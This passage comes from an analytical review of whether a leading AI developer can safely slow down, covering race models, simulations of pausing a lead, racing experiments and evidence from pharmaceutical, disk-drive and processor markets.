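The psychologist Charles Osgood developed this into a strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side begins with conciliatory steps that are small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. It then takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. A developer six months ahead could delay one training run by a month, announce what matching step it would accept, and delay the next run only if its rival took that step.

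However, a small step proves little. A leader that intends to race might also accept a one-month delay, especially if the delay brings good publicity or allows time for repairs. A step is more informative when an insincere leader would lose more by taking it, but this also increases the loss to a sincere leader whose rival does not respond. Letting outsiders verify the pause may be a better way to make it convincing, because verification can expose a false pause without making a real one much more burdensome.

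When the danger is in the middle range and the rival seeks profit, the leader also has to show that it would start racing again. If the leader slows down because it has lost the will to compete, or has promised to stop whatever happens, the rival earns more by racing (0.417 rather than 0.400 in the example). The leader therefore needs to keep its staff and computers ready and say in advance what would make it resume. But the rival may see this readiness as preparation for a secret sprint, which is another reason for verification.

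Even a credible offer fails if the follower thinks the danger is small. Suppose the leader believes the hazard is 0.9 and the follower believes it is 0.3. The follower then values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.400, so it races even if it is sure the leader would pace. A pause that sets the leader back might persuade the follower that the leader has seen something alarming, but technical trouble would explain the pause equally well. The leader would do better to show the follower the evidence of danger.

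Information can also calm a rival that wrongly thinks it is far behind, as the United States did in the late 1950s. In Schelling's example, two countries each feel secure as long as the other has fewer than twice as many missiles, so both can stop at a modest level if they know each other's numbers.

### How far the model applies to real developers

Fudenberg and Koh's main results in *Racing to Ruin* are for two identical firms. Their reasoning extends to more firms if each immediately sees when another stops, because each expects that if it stops, the others will follow until all have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh do not prove this for firms that can restart. With more firms, it is also more likely that at least one thinks the danger is small.

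The model is pessimistic in assuming that firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But the model also assumes that profits rise smoothly with capability, so no moment is decisive. A developer who believed that whoever is ahead at some critical moment will gain lasting power would be more tempted to break away, as in the races for one prize.

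The rate of safety progress is also set outside the model, so neither firm can change it. A leader that moved researchers from capability to safety might raise the line faster, which would make pacing easier to sustain and reduce the losses from it. But if safety researchers need the newest systems, a slowdown could hold them back. If the firms' choices affected *g* in either of these ways, the cutoffs could rise or fall.

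Development costs nothing in the model, so a pause saves no money. Real training runs are expensive, and the savings would make slowing down more attractive than it is in the model. The model also leaves out diffusion. It gives both firms the same maximum speed, but a real follower might lack the computers to catch up.

Uncertainty can take forms other than a simple lag. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (2011), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, consider deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and problems of control. A company could sincerely promise to slow down while one of its teams kept racing, and its rival might reasonably treat this as a broken promise.

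Finally, an arrangement that benefits both firms can still be unsafe. For some combinations of danger and patience, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, with one racing above the safety line while the other waits. Each profits from being ahead during its turn, and both earn more than they would by pacing, but their cooperation exposes everyone to a danger that pacing would avoid.

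## Simulations: how long a lead lasts and when to spend it

Most theoretical models of races measure time in arbitrary units, so a leader cannot use them to judge whether it can safely lose a month or a year. In four papers from October and November 2026, Li Gan uses a single model of AI development to put dates on the race.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18-month race and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would progress and how hard alignment would be.

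Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, by the finish, the best AI makes research ten times as fast as it was at the start. At full speed, the leader therefore needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale but only 3 months for the second half. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months.

The benefit of delay is also an input to the simulations. The AI Futures Project guessed that independent risk assessments, with a legal cap on risk, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the race, and set the productivity of safety research to match. Because the simulations assume that a pause makes a leader safer, they can't be evidence for it, but they can show how the benefit changes with the timing of the pause, the use of the idle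 computers and the presence of a rival.

The rival is a country six months behind the leader, with less computing power. It learns about safety half as fast as a leader at full speed. It always races, even when the leader holds back, whereas a follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back in response.

### Why a six-month lead can allow a 12-month pause

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A developer that burns a lead slows down without falling behind, so catch-up time is the upper limit on how much time it can take.

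Suppose the leader halts with a capability gap of *G*. The follower's own research closes *a* units of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains. The gap therefore shrinks at the rate *a* + *δG*. Gan solves this for the time at which the gap reaches zero:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*/*a*.

The number *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. If *u* is 4, the follower has been getting four fifths of its progress from the leader.

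For example, let one unit of capability be what the leader gains in a month at full speed. The follower is 6 units behind and keeping pace, so it also gains 1 unit a month. About 0.2 of that comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month. Here is what happens if the leader stops:

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed (units per month) |
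|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers most of the distance in the first six months. A follower that relied only on its own research would keep moving at 1 unit a month and catch up in six months.

The 12 months used in the simulations comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the follower was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up. Gan worked backward from these figures to calculate what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion, which nobody has measured. With constant research speeds, the share is 94 percent if the lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six and 58 percent if it is eight. In the full model, where research accelerates, it is 81 percent for a six-month lead.

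A rival with more computing power would leave the leader much less time. If the follower had as many computers as the leader and did not depend on diffusion, it would close a six-month lead in 4.4 months, because its computing power would keep growing while the leader stood still. This case probably better describes two companies in the same country with similar resources, so a company should not assume that a six-month lead over a domestic competitor allows a year's pause.

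Better security can lengthen the pause by reducing diffusion. If the leader halved the rate at which its findings reached the follower, it could pause for about 15 months instead of 12 before losing its lead.

### How slowly the leader can move

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Diffusion alone never carries the follower past the leader, since the follower has nothing left to copy once the two are level.

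If the leader advances at speed *ν*, the gap moves toward

*G*\* = (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*.

In the example above, a leader at full speed keeps its 6-unit gap. At half speed, the gap shrinks toward 2.2 units, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 7. At a fifth of full speed, the gap shrinks toward zero but never closes. At a tenth, the follower overtakes after about 16 months, unless the race ends first. A leader can therefore stay ahead while losing most of the time it would have to respond to a surprise.

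In Gan's full model, the follower's own research is 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. The leader can put as little as 0.85 percent of its computing power into capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent, and still stay ahead until it finishes. But it then takes 47 months to finish instead of 18, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

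A leader this much faster can even recover from being passed. In one of Gan's scenarios, it stops for 36 months, loses the lead, and still finishes first in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own slow research. The leader recovers because it has more computing resources, not because of its head start.

### What happens if the rival keeps racing

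Total risk depends heavily on what the leader chooses. The table's middle columns assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, while the last column assumes that the danger from each country continues until that country completes its own program.

| Leader's policy | Total risk | Part that comes from the follower | Total risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
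| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with freed computing power going to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Does not slow down, but raises safety from 5 to 25 percent of computing power | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Uses 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout | 41% | 31% | 86% |
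| Uses 0.85 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The two 12-month pauses differ in how the leader uses its capability researchers' computers. If it moves them to safety research, it learns about safety more than twice as fast as usual, and by the end of the year the danger at every later level of capability is about 11 percent of what it would have been. If the computers serve customers instead, the leader learns about safety at half the usual rate, and the danger falls only to about 60 percent.

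A leader can also reduce risk without slowing down. If it takes computing power from customers and puts a quarter of its total computing power into safety, total risk falls from 80 to 57 percent, which is better than pausing for a year and serving customers during the pause. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that doing more of this work early helps, because knowledge gained early protects every later system. With no rival in the model, such a program cuts the leader's risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any advance in capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of the services they would have received during the race.

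### Why slowing down late can increase the risk

The two worst policies in the table both slow the leader mainly near the end. Under a risk ceiling, the leader moves at full speed until its monthly hazard reaches a fixed limit, then slows just enough to stay within it and puts the freed computing power into safety. Under the other policy, researchers may use only AI models from a set number of months earlier, which slows them most when models are improving fastest.

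With no rival in the model, the ceiling rule reduces the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag rule reduces it to 68 percent. But with a rival, the ceiling raises total risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

The increase comes from the follower. A slow finish gives the follower time to catch up when the leader is already very capable, so the follower copies a dangerous system instead of an early one. The follower has done much less safety research and has no ceiling, and the danger continues because nobody has finished. Under the ceiling, the part of total risk that comes from the follower rises from 13 to 47 percent, while the part from the leader falls only from 67 to 49 percent.

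If the leader pauses at the start, the follower can catch up only to a system that is not yet very dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the leader runs about a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each month during such a pause. At full speed, a month at the level of risk reached just before the finish would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would rather slow down late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can do more useful safety work. This is partly why it prefers risk assessments to fixed limits on computing power. The disagreement depends on what a developer does when it slows down. The AI Futures Project wants companies to withdraw a system that shows signs of misalignment until they have good safeguards. In Gan's model, a leader that slows down keeps using its most capable system, so waiting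 near the finish is very dangerous. Withdrawing that system would remove much of the danger the leader creates during a late pause, but it would not restrain the follower.

### If the follower stays dangerous after losing

If the danger from each country lasts until that country finishes, total risk after a year's pause spent on safety is 94 percent instead of 29 percent. The leader has made its own systems much safer, but the follower still runs its race with poor safety knowledge.

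In that case, the follower's safety matters most. Gan finds that if the follower learned about safety as fast as a leader at full speed, total risk after the pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If the follower kept learning slowly but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, total risk would be 47 percent. A leader that expects its rival to finish anyway therefore has a strong reason to share what it learns during a pause. This holds only if the follower does not use the knowledge to go faster, which it would do in the extension of Armstrong's race.

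How slowly the leader should go also depends on whether the first finish ends the danger. If it does, using only 0.85 percent of the leader's computing power for capability research is much worse than a 12-month pause, because the follower has so long to cause a catastrophe. If it does not, this is the safest policy in the table, with a total risk of 67 percent. A very slow leader gives the follower little to copy, so the follower takes almost four years to finish and does more safety research on the way. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slower American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to learn from or steal.

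### What one laboratory achieves among equals

The follower in these simulations has a fixed plan. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead lets rivals choose how fast to go, although each must keep its research share constant. Three identical laboratories start level and compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Gan adjusts the importance of speed so that each laboratory puts half of its computing power into capability research, and total risk is again 75 percent.

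One laboratory then slows down. The table compares the result with a rule that makes all three do the same.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Research share its rivals choose | Total risk | Total risk if all three follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The lowest research share would be best for the three laboratories together. A laboratory that adopts it alone achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 percent.

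Most of the benefit comes directly from the restrained laboratory rather than from its influence on its rivals. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, total risk would have been about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by only another 4 percentage points.

Rivals do not always slow down. When one laboratory holds back, the others become more likely to win, which affects them in two ways. A laboratory that expects to win has more to lose from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to be careful. But a small head start changes the odds most when they are close to even, so a laboratory that previously had little chance may find speed more worthwhile. Gan shows that when all laboratories are level, rivals answer a small slowdown by slowing down too if

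prize / value each laboratory keeps without the prize > *N*(*N* − 2),

where *N* is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times what each keeps anyway, and with five, more than 15 times. A restrained laboratory is therefore more likely to provoke its rivals into speeding up when it has many of them.

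Gan's three laboratories sit exactly on the boundary, so they do not respond to a very small slowdown. They respond to a large one because it raises each rival's chance of winning to almost one half, and at that point a further gain in speed is worth about a tenth less to the rival.

Restraint achieves less in the three-laboratory simulation than in the two-country one because each laboratory causes only a third of the danger. In the two-country race, the leader causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of danger, so its precautions matter far more. A leader barely ahead of several similar companies is closer to the three-laboratory case.

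### The case for saving a lead

Some people who favor slowing down think a leader should wait before doing so. Stein-Perlman argues in *Slowing AI* that time is generally more valuable in "crunch time", shortly before developers deploy the systems that matter most. By then, AI can help more with safety research, researchers know better what the dangerous systems will look like, and governments may be more willing to act. Developers can also apply burdensome precautions to the specific systems that need them. A leader that uses up its lead now can't use it later, when it would do more good. Grace's list of arguments against slowing down now includes a stronger version, that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do safety work.

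Gan tests part of this argument in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which has no rival. The value of pausing for one more month is

*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the total hazard still to come, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current system for another month. At the start, *A* is 1.39 (equivalent to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe), *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so the month removes about 0.117 of hazard. By month 15, more of the danger has passed, *A* is 1.04, and *w* has risen to 0.053. A month's pause now removes only about 0.04. After month 15.9, pausing adds to the risk.

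This calculation assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout, which supporters of waiting deny. Gan therefore also considers cases where safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and where early knowledge partly stops applying to later systems. In each case, the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its computing from capabilities to safety.

| Assumption about safety research | Best month to begin the pause |
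|---|---|
| Productivity stays the same and early knowledge keeps its value | 0 |
| Productivity triples during the race | 0 |
| Half of early knowledge loses its value by the end | 2.1 |
| Productivity triples and half of early knowledge loses its value | 9.2 |

In the last case, waiting until month 9.2 reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately. Better research tools alone don't justify waiting in these examples, because the early systems would go without the extra protection. An increase much larger than threefold could change this. The model also leaves out some of Stein-Perlman's reasons for waiting, such as governments becoming more willing to act.

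In Gan's model, a leader with a rival can do better in a longer race by delaying its pause than by pausing immediately. If the race takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best time for the leader to begin its pause is month 14.8. Total risk is then 49 percent, compared with 87 percent if both countries race.

The two sides also mean different things by "early". Gan's race begins when AI can already automate programming for machine learning, a point that supporters of waiting might well call crunch time. In the simulations, slowing down near the start of that period works better than slowing down at its end. They don't test whether a developer should have slowed down years earlier, when its systems could contribute much less to safety research.

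### Whether a leader can spend its lead twice

Whether a leader can use up its lead only once depends on where the lead comes from. In the example with constant speeds, the leader stays 6 units ahead because it does more research than the follower. If it pauses for six months, the gap falls to 1.9 units. After it returns to full speed, the gap grows back to 4.1 units in six months and 5.2 in a year, because the leader makes new discoveries faster than the follower can copy them.

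If the leader is ahead only because it started earlier, and both sides do research at the same speed, a six-month pause permanently shortens its lead by six months. But a leader with far more computing power than its rival can slow down somewhat early on and still have a lead to use later. A leader among companies of similar size has more reason to save its lead.

Saving a lead for later is also risky, because the leader may not recognize the right moment to use it. The blogger felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that developers may be in a critical period without being sure of it. Staying in that period longer also gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model, so the extra time could do harm unless people use it to prepare.

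### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Another argument for waiting is that a pause may only delay progress and then speed it up. A leader can keep adding computers while it holds back, and when it resumes, it may move through the most dangerous stages too quickly for anyone to adapt. Carlsmith mentions this buildup, often called an overhang, as a possible downside of restraint.

In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause reduces the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers an extreme case in which the leader learns nothing about safety. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the leader waits. But the leader then has four times as much computing power as it would have had at that stage, so it spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous systems. That removes 0.201 of hazard, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about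 70 percent. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the wait adds more hazard than the faster progress removes, so the risk rises.

This result depends on Gan's assumption that faster progress does not increase the step hazard of each gain in capability. If rapid jumps are more dangerous than gradual progress, for example because developers have no time to notice warning signs, the buildup could make a pause harmful. Gan acknowledges this, and the model provides no evidence about whether rapid jumps are more dangerous.

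After a year's pause, a leader that has accumulated more computers could repeat its original path with one eighth of its computing power in capability research instead of one half, and use much of the rest for safety. Whether it would do so depends on the follower. If the follower has caught up during the pause, the leader has a strong competitive reason to use its extra computers to go faster, and the follower's computing power has grown as well.

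## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk-taking

In the models and simulations, the follower's reaction to a slower leader follows from assumptions. Experimenters can instead pair people in a race, pay them according to the result and record what they do. Most of these experiments measure only effort, but one from 2026 also lets players choose between safe and unsafe progress.

### A race with safe and unsafe moves

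In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked online participants to act as rival technology companies. In each round, both players in a pair chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

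The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser faced no such risk. After every round, both players saw each other's moves, earnings, risk and position.

These rules make it tempting to break away from a safe rival. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

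| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against an always Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a separate gambling task to show which participants would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the analysis, 56 percent of moves were Unsafe at both risk levels. At that rate, a winner in the 90 percent treatment had about an even chance of losing everything.

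The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, and 64 percent of moves in it were Unsafe. But South Africans made up 69 percent of its participants and only 23 percent of those in the 60 percent treatment, so the difference in Unsafe moves may not come from the risk alone. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the treatments do not differ significantly.

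### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, which are more likely to be due to chance. They estimated how a player's next choice related to the previous round's moves and the gap between the players.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor. Take a player who has just chosen Safe and would choose Unsafe half the time if the rival had also chosen Safe. If the rival had instead chosen Unsafe, the estimate rises to about 65 percent. (The coefficient is 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the regression also includes the player's first move.)

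This may overstate the copying, since in some pairs both people like to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance a regression that gives each pair its own baseline. Its coefficient is only 0.28 and just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). With that coefficient, the estimate rises from 50 to 57 percent instead of 65. However, earlier copying can also make a pair similar, so the planned regression may understate the effect.

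The evidence about being ahead is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a larger lead was associated with less Unsafe play. This association was barely significant in the regression that includes the first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the one that excludes it (*p* = 0.113). It also depended on the player's own previous choice. The table uses the coefficients from the regression with the first move and assumes a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when tied.

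| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

Being ahead seems to reduce risk-taking only among players who are already being careful. In simpler regressions that do not separate these players from the others, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The paper's title, which says falling behind drives unsafe development, therefore overstates the evidence.

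Two features of the game also make the gap hard to interpret. Everyone starts level, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. Leaders are therefore people who tend to choose Unsafe, which could hide any effect of being ahead on making players more cautious. Because only winners can suffer a setback, a player who is sure to lose can earn an extra 1.4 units per round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. Some followers may have chosen Unsafe for that reason rather than to catch up.

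If the patterns are real, a leader that slows down could make the race safer or more dangerous. The follower may copy the leader's visible restraint, and the smaller gap relieves some of the pressure on the follower. But the leader comes under more pressure as its lead shrinks, and if it returns to Unsafe moves, the follower may copy those too.

In the regression behind the table, copying is the stronger association. The rival's switch from Unsafe to Safe has about the same association with a player's next move as two extra steps of lead. A leader that plays Safe against an Unsafe rival loses half a step per round, so losing two steps would take four rounds. The comparison is rough because, as Fernández Domingos and Han warn, these associations do not isolate cause and effect.

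They also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When imitation of success is strong, the dominant strategy at a maximum risk of 90 percent is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 60 percent, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy. If two players who copy each other start with the same move, Safe or Unsafe, they keep repeating it, so a leader's early restraint would matter a great deal among such players.

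The actual participants, however, behaved almost identically at the two risk levels. The simulation matches their behavior best when success only weakly influences which strategies spread, so the match is not strong evidence for this explanation.

### Whether followers give up

Experiments on patent races test the discouragement effect more directly, although they don't involve a dangerous technology. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races based on Fudenberg and his coauthors' model with delayed information. In each round, players invested 0, 1 or 2 points, and the second point cost three times as much as the first. If both players invested, each also received a free point, a simple form of diffusion. The first to reach 16 points won.

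In theory, level players should invest 2 points, a leader at least two points ahead should invest 1, and its follower should quit. Kassab and Xie varied the starting gap and the distance to the finish, and recorded these average investments:

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, and players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. But followers did not give up as readily as they should have, even allowing for those who were only one point behind and still had a reason to try. Experience made some of them give up more. In long races, followers who had already played the short races invested 0.59 on average, compared with 1.10 for those who had not.

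A leader that slowed down in this race could not count on its rival to quit. Letting the rival draw level would also be costly, because players in the long races invested about twice as much when level as when behind.

Diffusion may also encourage followers to keep investing. After a round in which both players received the free point, followers invested about one point more than after other rounds. However, a follower received the free point only if it had invested, so part of this difference arises because the other rounds include followers who had already stopped investing.

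In a 2002 experiment, the economist Daniel Zizzo found less support for Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not become a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the finish, as the model predicted. But players generally invested more as they progressed, so this increase may have had little to do with how close the rivals were.

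Luck could explain why the discouragement effect was clearer in Kassab and Xie's experiment than in Zizzo's. Progress in Kassab and Xie's race was certain, so a follower far behind could catch up only if the leader let it. In Zizzo's race, a follower could always hope for a lucky run. The outcome of AI research is also uncertain, so Zizzo's result is an important reason to doubt that a large lead will make a real rival give up.

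### When the race continues

*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studies a race with no fixed end and a series of prizes. In theory, small changes in the rules determine whether competition continues or one player settles into a lasting lead. Players in the experiment were much less sensitive to the rules. An earlier version, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that one player tended to become entrenched in three of the four treatments, all but a control treatment. Players invested most when they were close together in the race, and on average they invested more than the theory predicted.

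Breitmoser and colleagues could explain most of these results by assuming that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Because the leads lasted, a leader that pauses may not recover its place.

Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, found a similar tendency in a market experiment. Players whose firms began with lower costs were more likely to invest in lowering them further, so their initial advantage grew. Players also invested more than the equilibrium prediction, which made the advantage grow faster.

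How hard a follower tries depends partly on what it would earn by catching up with the leader. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied these earnings in two experiments on step-by-step innovation. When tied players earned less, they invested more and followers invested less, as the theory predicts. In a fiercely competitive market, a leader can therefore slow down with less risk of prompting its follower to try harder, but the race will be more intense if the follower catches up.

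Players may also agree to share the work. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose their investments together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with one ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This suggests that a leader could make an agreement easier to reach by letting its rival catch up, though the agreement might fail near the finish, when the race is most dangerous.

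### Gambling from behind

Patent-race experiments usually let players choose how much to invest but not how much risk to take. Tournament experiments fill part of this gap. In a review of them, Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. But the results vary with relative standing, earlier wins and losses, and the details of the contest.

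Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professional weightlifters, who announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Athletes just behind the leaders took greater risks than the leaders or those far down the ranking. This fits the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a distant follower may start to gamble as it gets closer to the leader.

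But an athlete who attempts too much weight mainly harms their own result, so these studies do not show that people who are behind will also endanger others.

### An experiment on slowing down

None of these experiments forces a leader to slow down, so they show how people behave at different gaps between leader and rival, but not what happens when restraint changes the gap. In the 2026 experiment, a disaster hurts only the Unsafe winner, who loses at most a few pounds. Real developers have far more to gain and can endanger people outside the race. They are also organizations, in which investors, managers and safety staff may disagree about how fast to go.

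A more direct test could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment by giving one randomly chosen player a head start. The leader would then be no more inclined to take risks than the follower. A disaster, whoever caused it, would wipe out both players' earnings and cancel a donation to charity. The lost donation would represent harm to outsiders.

Partway through the experiment, some leaders would pause for three rounds while the rest continued. Some of these leaders would choose to pause, and the computer would impose the pause on others at random. Followers would know which kind of pause had occurred. If followers become more careful only after a voluntary pause, they are responding to the leader's example, but if their behavior changes equally after both kinds, they are responding to the leader's smaller lead.

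The experimenters would also need to vary the size of the head start and whether the pause makes the leader's later moves safer. They would mainly measure total risk by the end of the race, not the number of Unsafe moves.

This would require a larger sample than the 2026 experiment, which had 49 to 70 pairs per treatment. If the pause changed followers' behavior by about eight percentage points, the difference between the 10 and 60 percent treatments, the experimenters would need about 135 pairs per treatment for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, since each pair has only one follower.

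## Data from commercial and scientific races

Companies and scientists race for higher stakes than players in an experiment, but nobody assigns their leads at random. A firm that is behind may also be poorer or worse managed than the leader, so researchers have to separate the effect of the gap from these other differences.

### Drug companies that barely react to each other

In *Racing to Invest* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson looked for racing in drug discovery. Ten American and European companies, which together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, gave them confidential records of spending on individual research programs over 20 years.

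If companies race, extra spending by one should prompt its rivals to spend more. But Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between companies' spending after allowing for events that affected all of them, such as a scientific breakthrough. Cockburn later explained in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999) that a program's spending depended almost entirely on its spending the year before. Companies rarely open or close programs, and they usually keep funding steady for three to five years.

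In Cockburn and Henderson's data, a company whose rivals produced 10 percent more important patents per dollar than average was itself about 2 percent more productive than average. In a race to one prize, a rival's success should instead make a company less productive, because it leaves less to discover. Cockburn and Henderson interpret the link as knowledge spreading between companies. If they are right, a leader that did less research would also slow its followers a little.

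The study covers only drug discovery, not the later clinical trials, where companies may compete differently. Cockburn acknowledges that weak correlation could also mean that some followers had given up, so the results do not rule out the discouragement effect. They do suggest that where budgets are this steady, a rival would be slow to speed up or slow down in response to a leader's pause.

### Disk drives and the cost of moving late

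Makers of computer disk drives reacted to the gap more clearly. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) finds that firms behind the leader innovated more, even after controls for technological opportunity, access to finance and firm turnover. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where many firms were entering. In both cases, rivals may have less reason to watch each other.

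This is evidence against the idea that followers give up. It is weaker evidence that they overtake the leader, because a follower's innovations may include steps the leader had already taken.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) studies how disk drive manufacturers responded to new technology. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the industry moved through five generations of drives, from 14-inch to 2.5-inch disks. According to Igami's 2013 draft, only about half of the established manufacturers ever moved to a new generation. Those that did moved about two years later than new entrants, and the others gradually disappeared as demand for their old products shrank.

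To find out why, Igami built a model of the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, in which firms decide each year whether to enter, leave, stay or introduce the new product. Igami fitted the model to firms' actual decisions from 1981 to 1998, then simulated the industry again with firms ignoring one motive at a time. The replacement effect, in which a new product takes sales from the firm's old one, explained at least 57 percent of the difference in innovation between established firms and entrants. The established firms delayed even though they could innovate more cheaply and had strong reasons to introduce the new drives before their rivals.

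This delay is the closest parallel in these commercial studies to a leader slowing down, although the firms delayed to protect their sales. Many of them ended up losing the market. But the established firms include everyone who made the older drives, not just the front-runner, so the figures do not show how often the front-runner lost its place.

The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* also uses disk drive data from 1977 to 1997 and finds that leadership tends to persist within mature generations. A leader that pauses in the middle of a generation may therefore be less likely to lose its lead than one that pauses as the next generation begins.

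### Whether a close rival makes the leader faster

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated a model of the market for computer processors and then simulated it without AMD, Intel's only close rival. In the simulation, Intel's processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster, but higher prices would have cost customers $12 billion a year. Processors last for years, so even a monopolist has to keep improving them to persuade people to replace the ones they own, and a monopolist can charge more for each improvement.

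In this case, the leader's speed did not come mainly from fear of its rival. But the simulation shows the effect of removing Intel's rival, not the effect of a larger lead, and it does not measure how carefully Intel tested its products.

Other economists have compared whole industries. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) used data on British listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an inverted U.

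They explain the curve with the theory of step-by-step innovation, in which competition encourages firms with similar technology to innovate but discourages firms that are behind. As the theory predicts, the curve was steeper in industries where firms had similar technology.

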